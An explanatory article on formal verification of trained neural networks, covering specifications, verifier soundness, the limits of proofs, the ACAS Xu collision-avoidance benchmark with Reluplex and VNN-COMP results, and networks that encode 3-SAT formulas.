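# Formal verification of neural networks after training: what it needs, what it assumes and how far it scales

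## What is checked once a network has been trained

Formal verification of a neural network uses software to prove that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. The method comes from hardware and software engineering, where engineers had long used it to prove properties of chip designs, compilers and operating-system kernels before it was applied to neural networks. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a policy report on how AI developers could back up their claims, judged the techniques for machine learning to be in their infancy. It named three obstacles: writing formal claims about a learned model, representing the model mathematically, and coping with its size. An annual contest for the tools, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), began the same year. Thirteen tools took part in the latest round (Ladner,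 Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

A neural network passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, through a sequence of layers. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the step at layer i as zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each result. Below, "weights" includes these constants. A common choice for σ is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network's architecture is the number and size of its layers and how they are connected.

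To train a neural network, a program repeatedly runs it on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When training ends, the file of weights and the description of the architecture together define one fixed mathematical function.

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the rest easier to follow. It has one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

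f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The claim to check is that f(x) is at most 1.25 for every x from −1 to 2.

### Specifications and verdicts

That claim is a specification, which has the general form "for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y", where X is the input region and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. In the example, X is all numbers from −1 to 2 and Y is all numbers up to 1.25. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the two parts the precondition and the postcondition, terms also used in software engineering.

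The most studied specification is local robustness. Researchers pick one input x₀, such as a photograph with a known label, and let X be all inputs within a small distance ε of it. Y is the set of outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. The usual distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, so ε = 0.01 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.01 at the same time.

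A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. In a simple example from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), f(x) = x, X is the set of numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The input 0.99 is in X and its output is 0.99, so the specification is false. Verifiers, the programs that check specifications, generally look for a counterexample and prove the specification if they can show that none exists, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains.

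A verifier can return one of three verdicts on a specification: "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A sound verifier never returns "holds" for a false specification, and a complete one, given enough time, proves every true specification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives nearly the same definitions, while Liu and colleagues add that a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and never wrongly returns "violated". Neither property is worth much alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "holds" meets both definitions of completeness.

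A reported counterexample is also easier for an outsider to confirm than a verdict of "holds". Anyone with the network can run the counterexample through it and look at the output, whereas a verdict of "holds" covers infinitely many inputs, so no single run can confirm it.

### Testing the same claim

The obvious alternative is to test the network on some inputs. At x = −1, −0.5 and 0, the example network outputs 0. At 0.5 it outputs 0.5, and at 1, 1.5 and 2 it outputs 1. The largest output in these seven tests is 1, well below the limit of 1.25, so it would be reasonable to expect the specification to hold.

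Now take a second network, with three more neurons:

g(x) = f(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 1.2) − 20·ReLU(x − 1.25) + 10·ReLU(x − 1.3)

The extra terms cancel everywhere except between 1.2 and 1.3, where they make a narrow spike. g and f have the same outputs at all seven test points, but g(1.25) = 1.5, so g violates the specification. The seven tests therefore cannot prove that f satisfies it, since g gives the same results and does not. More tests would make the violation easier to find, but g breaks the limit only between 1.225 and 1.275, which is one sixtieth of X, and a hundred random tests would all miss it nearly one time in five. With ten inputs, and a violation that fills a sixtieth of the range in each, the chance that a random test finds it is below one in 10¹⁷.

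Skilled testers have good methods of searching for failures, but these can still miss many of them. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, to give a wrong answer at ten chosen points each while behaving robustly everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, a search that moves an input step by step towards a wrong answer, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. They also ran a second suite of attacks. Together, the attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the researchers measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly.

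Zhou and colleagues planted those failures deliberately, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often such points occur in ordinary networks. It does show that failing to find one, even after a computationally intensive search of a tiny network, doesn't prove that none exist.

Testing has the advantage over proof that it runs the real program on the real machine. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) judge automated testing to be currently more effective than software verifiers for checking the low-level code that runs a network, although testing cannot prove that code correct.

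Deciding whether f satisfies the property requires knowing how f behaves between the test points. The weights determine this behavior, and a verifier can analyze it by splitting X into cases or by computing guaranteed limits layer by layer, a method called bound propagation.

### Why the training run drops out

A trained network can be verified without knowing how it was trained. A specification involves only X, f and Y, and the architecture and weights determine f completely. If two laboratories train on different data with different code but arrive at the same weights in the same architecture, their networks compute the same function, and any specification that holds for one holds for the other.

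The inputs that verifiers accept fit this argument. In Liu and colleagues' code, a verification problem is a record with fields for the network, the input set and the output set. A VNN-COMP instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In the competition's newest specification language, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a solver receives a query and the accompanying model files. None of these formats has a field for training data, training code or logs. One VNN-COMP benchmark even consists of networks that were never trained, because a program derives their weights from logical formulas. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) accordingly puts methods for trained models in their own category.

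Roy and colleagues adopt a still stronger principle, that a query should constrain the function a network represents, whatever the internal details of the file. Swapping the two neurons in the running example changes the weight tables but not f, so it doesn't affect whether the specification is true. The effort needed to prove the specification, however, does depend on how the weights express the function. Relusplitter, a program that supplied a benchmark for the 2026 competition, rewrites a network as an equivalent one on which the same specification is harder to verify. A verifier with a time limit may prove the specification for the original network but run out of time on the rewritten one.

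Verification after training is attractive to an outside evaluator because it doesn't require knowing how the network was trained. The SoundnessBench networks were trained to hide failures, but a sound verifier would not certify them even if the evaluator didn't know that. The evaluator does need the network's weights, because querying a running system only allows testing, and a company may be reluctant to share them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested that encrypted computation might one day let developers share sensitive models with auditors more securely.

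Retraining or compressing a network usually changes the function it computes as well as its weights, so a proof about the old version does not automatically carry over. Someone has to repeat the proof, or prove that the old and new versions stay close for inputs in X. Roy and colleagues included support for such two-network queries in their language.

In practice, how a network was trained still matters because it affects how hard the network is to verify. Checking local robustness also requires data, since the points x₀ in the specifications have to come from some collection, though not necessarily the training set. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find the centre of a toy-brick track in images from a robot car's camera. They trained one version on 385 images alone and another with an added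 penalty for breaking a robustness constraint. Such a penalty encourages robustness but doesn't guarantee it, so they ran verification on both versions after training.

The results were poor. Bukhari and colleagues took one image, 112 pixels wide, and let each normalised pixel value vary by 0.001. The tool NNV placed the horizontal coordinate of the track centre between 9 and 107 for the first version and between 8 and 107 for the second. With a variation of 0.01, the limits spanned the whole image for both. They interpreted this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but loose approximations inside NNV would produce the same figures, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

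### What a proof leaves open

Even if a sound verifier returns "holds", that result cannot answer some questions people often have about a network.

Accuracy on new data is checked separately from robustness. A network that outputs "cat" for every image is robust to small changes in its input but wrong about every dog. Local robustness specifications guard against this by requiring the right label at x₀, but each proof then covers only the surroundings of that one image. Neither accuracy nor the share of images with proven robustness can be worked out from the other, as two image classifiers in the 2026 competition show. Both learned from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the specification allowed each pixel to change by 2/255 of its range. Ladner and colleagues report that the narrower network classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and that 66.04% were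 both classified correctly and proved robust by a verifier. The wider network was more accurate, at 85.37%, but its provable share was only 60.28%. It may not actually be less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, against 6.58% for the narrower network.

A proof also doesn't show what the training data contained. In the running example, f is the same function whether its weights came from training on a million data points or someone typed them in. Claims about consent, copyright or personal information in a dataset therefore need historical evidence, such as the audit trails that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommends, which can include logs of training runs. Networks sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can extract them. Looking for memorised data is a different kind of investigation from verification, and finding none would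 not show that the data was absent from the training set.

A verifier that only has to decide whether the specification holds on X does not need to check how the network behaves outside X. Consider h(x) = f(x) + ReLU(x − 2). Between −1 and 2 the added term is zero, so h and f are identical there and the specification has the same truth value for both. At x = 100, however, f outputs 1 and h outputs 99.

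### Six assumptions

A finished proof is about a mathematical function. Drawing a conclusion from it about a robot or an aircraft requires six further assumptions, few of which a verifier can confirm by itself.

The first is that the weights in the proof are the weights in use. This can fail if the network is updated after the check or if its file format is converted. Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion from the original program as largely manual and unverified. The verifier checks the converted network, and most publications assume that the result extends to the original. ONNX also has no precise mathematical definition. Its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula. Roy and colleagues point out that the older version of the specification language could describe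 only one network at a time, so users with several networks merged them into one file for verification but deployed the separate files.

Someone also has to write a specification that captures what people want. This is easy for "the output is at most 1.25" and very hard for "the car recognises traffic signs", which Kwiatkowska and Zhang give as an example of a task that is difficult to specify. No one has a formula for the set of all images that show a stop sign, so local robustness is checked instead, though it matters to a driver only indirectly. The specification can also contain mistakes. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics grew to a couple of thousand lines in the older specification language, and the person writing it had to negate the condition by hand. If they leave one of the incorrect classes out of the negated condition,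 the verifier may correctly prove a weaker property than the user believes.

The region X must cover the inputs that will occur. In use, a network receives only a small part of all possible inputs, and for most tasks nobody can define that part exactly. The usual workaround, described by Cordeiro and colleagues, is to take a small region around each known data point and hope that the union of these regions is close enough. Bukhari and colleagues concluded from their own attempt that this leaves no real guarantee for unseen data. The regions can be very small. MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark for cameras on indoor robots, is used to check whether a classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves. Its example distance is 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre), far less than a moving robot shakes.

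Fourth, the proof must use the same arithmetic as the computer that runs the network. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round to finite precision, so a property proved by a narrow margin can fail on the actual hardware. The new specification language requires users who want a real-number analysis to declare it, acknowledging that the result may be unsound.

Networks also sit inside larger systems, and the sensors, preprocessing and surrounding software must behave as the people doing the verification modelled them. Cordeiro and colleagues write the whole system as s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where e turns real-world objects into numbers, f is the network, u turns numbers back into decisions, and s is the program around them. Verifying the complete program requires proving a property of f, showing that it yields the desired property of u ∘ f ∘ e, and showing that this in turn yields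 the desired property of the program. Even a yes-or-no input can cause problems. If e encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the convenient choice for X is every number from 0 to 1, and the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer. For the robot car, e included halving a colour image's width and height and removing the colour, so limiting changes to the small grey image is different from limiting changes to what the camera records.

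Finally, the verifier's code has to be correct, because programmers can make mistakes when they implement a sound algorithm. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or failures to supply a valid counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools in 2026. The counts range from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation. They combine both kinds of error, so they are not counts of false proofs alone.

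SoundnessBench isolates false proofs because its makers know where the counterexamples are. It exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on the same networks because both used a library with a bug in its code for average pooling, an operation that replaces patches of values with their means. The code assumed that the step from one patch to the next always equals the patch size. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The two tools often gave the same wrong answer on those networks, so comparing their results would often have missed the error. The cause of the third verifier's errors remains unknown.

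A partial remedy is to have the verifier output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, and the VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require this. The result then depends on the checker being correct. The verifier Marabou already produces such proofs, but its built-in checker also uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers have written a checker that uses exact arithmetic, but it runs more slowly.

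## Collision-avoidance networks for aircraft

Since 2017, researchers have tested verifiers on the same 45 small networks, which choose turn advisories for unmanned aircraft. The networks are an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the unmanned version of a successor to the collision-avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft carry. Developers first built ACAS Xu around a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace it need less than 3 megabytes.

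Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the distance ρ to the intruder, its direction θ and heading ψ (both relative to the aircraft's own heading), the aircraft's own speed v, the intruder's speed w, the time τ until the two lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers trained a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine chosen values of τ, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each of the resulting 45 networks takes the other five quantities as inputs.

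Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four advisories are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers of 50, and 13,305 weights. At four bytes per weight, all 45 networks take up about 2.4 megabytes.

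### What the networks should do

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, measured counterclockwise. C is the score for "clear of conflict".

Property 1 concerns an intruder that is more than ten miles away and much slower than the aircraft. "Clear of conflict" should then never get a very bad score:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v ≥ 1,145 and w ≤ 60, then C ≤ 1,500.

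Property 3 covers an intruder that is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not output "clear of conflict":

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960, then C is not the lowest score.

Property 8 applies to a single network, the one for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost. If the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in roughly the same direction, there is no reason to start a new manoeuvre:

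if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200, then the lowest score belongs to "clear of conflict" or "weak left".

### The first verified networks

In 2017, proving anything about a network of 300 neurons was new. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces automated verification back to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, two of the survey's four authors. Pulina and Tacchella proved that a network's single output stays between two limits as long as its inputs stay in given ranges. Their networks used smooth S-shaped functions instead of ReLU. They replaced each curve with straight segments and gave the result to a general-purpose logic solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the original network, they refined the segments and tried again.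 In a 2012 follow-up paper, the largest network they could handle had 20 hidden neurons.

Later methods reached larger networks by proving less. Katz and colleagues describe one that shrinks the input region until no ReLU in it can switch between zero and positive, and another that replaces the region with a finite set of points and so can miss failures between them. Their own aim was to cover a whole region with all its switches. (Leofante and colleagues credit them with 1,800 ReLU neurons, apparently by multiplying the total of 300 by the six layers.)

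### Proof by cases

Without ReLU, a network would be a single linear formula, which is easy to check. A ReLU neuron is either on and outputs its weighted sum unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear again, so a verifier can prove a specification by checking the on/off patterns one at a time.

The running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x from −1 to 2, has two neurons and so four patterns:

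| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Where this happens | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x from −1 to 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x from 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| on | on | x from 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | nowhere: x cannot be below 0 and above 1 | none |

In every case f(x) is at most 1, so the claim that it is at most 1.25 is true. The same method finds the spike in g that the seven tests missed. For x between 1.2 and 1.25, only one of the three extra neurons is on, and g(x) = 1 + 10(x − 1.2), which reaches 1.5.

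Verification is difficult because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, whose weighted sums can be positive or negative within the input region. A neuron whose sum keeps the same sign throughout the region needs no case distinction, but n unstable neurons give up to 2ⁿ patterns. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Many of them would be impossible, like the fourth one above, but a program would still have to determine which.

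### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so they expected their algorithm to be slow in the worst case and tried to make it fast in ordinary cases. The algorithm, Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex"), searches for a counterexample and proves the specification if none exists. For f, it would look for an x between −1 and 2 that gives an output y of at least 1.25.

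It first writes the network as equations. Each neuron gets two variables, b for its weighted sum and a for its output:

b₁ = x, b₂ = x − 1, y = a₁ − a₂

The limits are −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, y ≥ 1.25, a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0. All the constraints are linear except the two ReLUs, a₁ = max(0, b₁) and a₂ = max(0, b₂).

The simplex method is a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It starts by giving every variable a trial value that satisfies the equations, though some values may be outside their variables' limits. It then moves those variables back within their limits one at a time, adjusting others to keep the equations true. If the variable that has to move is determined by an equation, the algorithm rearranges the equation so that a different variable becomes the dependent one. If a variable is outside its limits and none of the variables it depends on can move to bring it back, the constraints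 have no solution.

Reluplex also lets the trial values break the ReLU constraints temporarily, and repairs them as it goes. Suppose it starts with b₂ = −1 and x, b₁, a₁, a₂ and y all zero. The output y is too low, so the simplex method raises a₁ to 1.25, which raises y to 1.25. Every limit now holds, but a₁ should be 0 because b₁ is 0. Reluplex can repair this by raising b₁ to 1.25. That moves x to 1.25 and b₂ to 0.25, so a₂ should now be 0.25. Correcting a₂ lowers y to 1, which is too low again. Each further round raises x by 0.25 until it passes 2.

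When a counterexample exists, repairs like these can reach it without splitting into cases. Here none exists, and Reluplex can prove that, also without splitting, by tightening the limits. Since y is at least 1.25 and a₂ is not negative, a₁ must be at least 1.25. A neuron with a positive output is on, so x equals a₁ and is also at least 1.25. Then b₂ is at least 0.25, so ReLU(x − 1) is on too. With both neurons on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.25, so the specification is true.

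In larger networks, some neurons usually remain undecided. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one part and off in the other, and tightens the limits again in each part. Katz and colleagues found the threshold of five by experiment. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the state of all the others. When a part ends in a contradiction, Reluplex identifies the earlier split that caused it and can discard several levels of splitting at once. If every part ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

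Katz and colleagues proved that this procedure is sound and complete when the arithmetic is exact. Their program used ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact calculation is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 rearrangements of the equations, it measured the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt the equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

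### Results in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit for each problem. Two of the four logic solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the rest, apparently whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds for each.

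The ten properties were much harder:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
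| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | none given |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
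| 9. Intruder near, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and left 5 open. Property 4 took about five minutes per network on average and property 1 nearly three hours. For the 41 proofs of property 1, Reluplex split about 37,000 times per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰.

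The size of the input region affected proof time as much as the network did. Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five input points for one network. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025, 22 minutes for 0.05 and about four hours for 0.1. A larger region generally contains more unstable neurons, so there are more cases to check.

Of the two violated properties, property 2 was wrongly specified. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. There had already been signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

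### Why this case suits verification

The lookup table is an independent reference for what the ACAS Xu networks should output, which most networks don't have. The table is imperfect, because it covers only separate points and a network can sometimes do better by varying smoothly between them, but it lets researchers tell a faulty network from a faulty specification.

The inputs are also physical quantities with known ranges. Distances run from 0 to 60,760 feet, angles cover a full circle, and speeds go up to 1,200 feet per second. A specification can therefore cover a whole type of encounter, not only the inputs close to one example. Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs for its network, which is partly why it was hard to prove or disprove. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters instead.

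Having only five inputs also limits the number of cases. Each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary and is on at one side and off at the other. Fifty such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁵ conceivable on/off patterns of 50 neurons. This limit no longer helps when there are thousands of inputs, as in an image.

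### What the proofs leave out

Each property describes the output of one network at one moment. The proofs take the distance, angles and speeds as given, so they don't cover errors in the sensor's measurement of the intruder's position. They also don't cover the code that selects one of the 45 networks. For example, the chosen values of τ jump from 60 seconds to 80, so that code needs a rule for 70.

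The proofs do not show that following the advisories prevents collisions. That also depends on whether the remote pilot or autopilot obeys, how quickly the aircraft turns, and what the intruder does next. In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they close the distance in less than a second. Proving that the network won't output "clear of conflict" at that point does not show that a turn of 3 degrees per second would still help. Other researchers had already analysed how aircraft move under a table-based version of ACAS X and looked for regions where collisions cannot occur. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that analysis with theirs but did not do so.

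### From days to seconds

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, started as a complete rewrite of it. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Marabou 2.0* that the tool now uses a procedure called DeepSoI by default. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total, whereas Reluplex repairs neurons one by one. Marabou also uses this total to help choose which neuron to split, and it recalculates the limits of each layer whenever it starts on a new case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still builds on the original algorithm, extending it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

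With so few inputs, a verifier can also split the input region instead of splitting on neurons. In the earlier example f, when x is between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 1. Treating these ranges separately shows only that f(x) is at most 2, which is too weak. When x is between −1 and 1, however, ReLU(x − 1) is always 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, which is enough for that part. If the verifier cuts the rest into four pieces of width 0.25, the same crude calculation gives at most 1.25 on each, so five pieces complete the proof. Halving each of five inputs once produces 32 pieces, while halving each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph would produce 2³⁰⁷². Marabou's parallel mode splits the input ranges by default when a network has ten inputs or fewer.

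The 2026 round of VNN-COMP included all ten properties. It checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, including the five cases that Reluplex had left open. They proved 139 specifications and found that 47 were violated. On the first 45 instances in the results, all of them true specifications, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each. All three tools ran on machines with graphics processors, so part of the gain comes from hardware rather than better algorithms.

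Most of the other tools came close. CORA answered 98.9% of the instances correctly, NeuralSAT and nnenum 98.4%, Bright 96.2%, ACT 95.7% and NNV 95.2%. SobolBox answered 84.4% correctly, n2v 63.4%, SuperSimple 49.5% and Agate 45.7%. These rates count correct answers whether or not the tool proved them. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as unsound, but 115 of them counted as correct.

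SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then computes limits for the whole input region at once, without splitting anything. It proved only 54 of the 139 true specifications, which gives some idea of how much splitting still matters. The other 85 needed some further step, even with modern methods of computing limits.

Three tools now answer all of the original instances, so these no longer separate the best verifiers, and researchers have started to ask harder questions about the same networks. The 2026 competition added 50 instances called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which require the newer specification language. α,β-CROWN answered all 50, PyRAT 40 and Vibecheck 38. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability that an input to the networks violates a version of property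 2, which is more informative than a single counterexample. One method in its comparison, based on branch and bound, timed out on every ACAS Xu network tested.

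## Networks built from logic formulas

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU, a benchmark of 100 untrained networks for which the correct answers were known in advance, unlike those for the ACAS Xu properties. Each network encodes a logic formula that Manino generated together with its answer, so a wrong verdict from a verifier is easy to spot. The encoding also shows why nobody has found a verifier that is fast on every network.

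The formulas come from a problem called 3-SAT. A formula has variables that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins up to three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Here is an example with three variables and four clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

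If x₁ is true, the second clause makes x₂ true, the third makes x₃ true, and the fourth then fails. So x₁ must be false. The first clause then requires x₂ or x₃ to be true, and the third requires x₃ to be true if x₂ is, so x₃ is true and x₂ can be true or false. That leaves two solutions. A fifth clause, (x₁ or not x₃), rules out both and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

### From clauses to neurons

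The network for this formula has three inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. Each clause becomes one neuron, ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals):

| Clause | Neuron |
|---|---|
| 1. x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) |
| 2. not x₁ or x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
| 3. not x₂ or x₃ | ReLU(x₂ − x₃) |
| 4. not x₁ or not x₃ | ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1) |
| 5. x₁ or not x₃ | ReLU(x₃ − x₁) |

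If all inputs are 0 or 1, a clause neuron outputs 0 when at least one of its literals is true and 1 when all are false. Let the network's first output, y₁, be 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons. Then y₁ is 1 if every clause is true and at most 0 otherwise:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | False among clauses 1–4 | y₁ with four clauses | y₁ with five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
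| 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 and 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

However, the inputs can also be fractions. If all three are ½, every clause neuron outputs 0 and y₁ is 1, even for the unsatisfiable formula. Setting every input to ½ has the same effect for any formula whose clauses all have two or three literals.

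A second output, y₂, detects this. It is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. For x up to ½, the second ReLU is 0 and the term equals x. Above ½, the term equals x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The term therefore rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0, and it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. At the cheating point, y₂ is 1.5.

The specification is that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A solution to the formula, written in zeros and ones, gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so it is a counterexample. Conversely, any counterexample gives a solution. The terms of y₂ are never negative, so if y₂ ≤ 0, they are all 0 and every input is 0 or 1. The clause neurons are never negative either, so if y₁ ≥ 1, they all output 0 and every clause is true. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and a verdict of "holds" proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

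A formula with c clauses and v variables needs one hidden neuron for each clause and two for each variable, or c + 2v in total. The four-clause formula therefore needs 10 and the five-clause one needs 11. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable, so none of the networks can have more than 700 hidden neurons.

### What splitting means here

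A verifier can prove the specification for the five-clause network with a single split. In a counterexample, every clause neuron outputs 0, so every weighted sum is at most 0. Clauses 2, 3 and 5 then give x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₁, so the three inputs are equal. Clause 1 makes their common value at least ⅓, and clause 4 makes it at most ½.

Linear reasoning can't go further, because fractions between ⅓ and ½ satisfy all five inequalities. So the verifier splits on the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − 1). If this neuron is off, x₁'s term in y₂ is x₁, and y₂ ≤ 0 forces x₁ to be 0. If it is on, the term is 1 − x₁, so x₁ must be 1. Neither value lies between ⅓ and ½, so no counterexample exists.

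Splitting on that neuron amounts to trying x₁ as false and then as true. Other formulas may need many more splits, and with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. Good SAT solvers avoid checking most of them, as Reluplex avoids checking most on/off patterns, but nobody has found a method that is fast for every formula.

### NP-completeness

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast algorithm can confirm a "yes" given suitable evidence. For 3-SAT, the evidence is a solution. For whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, it can be the on/off pattern of the neurons at the counterexample. The network is linear once the pattern is fixed, so a fast algorithm for solving linear constraints can check that a counterexample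 with that pattern exists.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm can translate every other problem in NP into it. The survey *Satisfiability Algorithms for Restricted Circuit Classes* recounts that Cook and Levin proved that 3-SAT is NP-complete. The encoding above quickly translates 3-SAT into a search for a counterexample, so that search is NP-complete too. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017, and the small groups of neurons they introduced inspired Manino.

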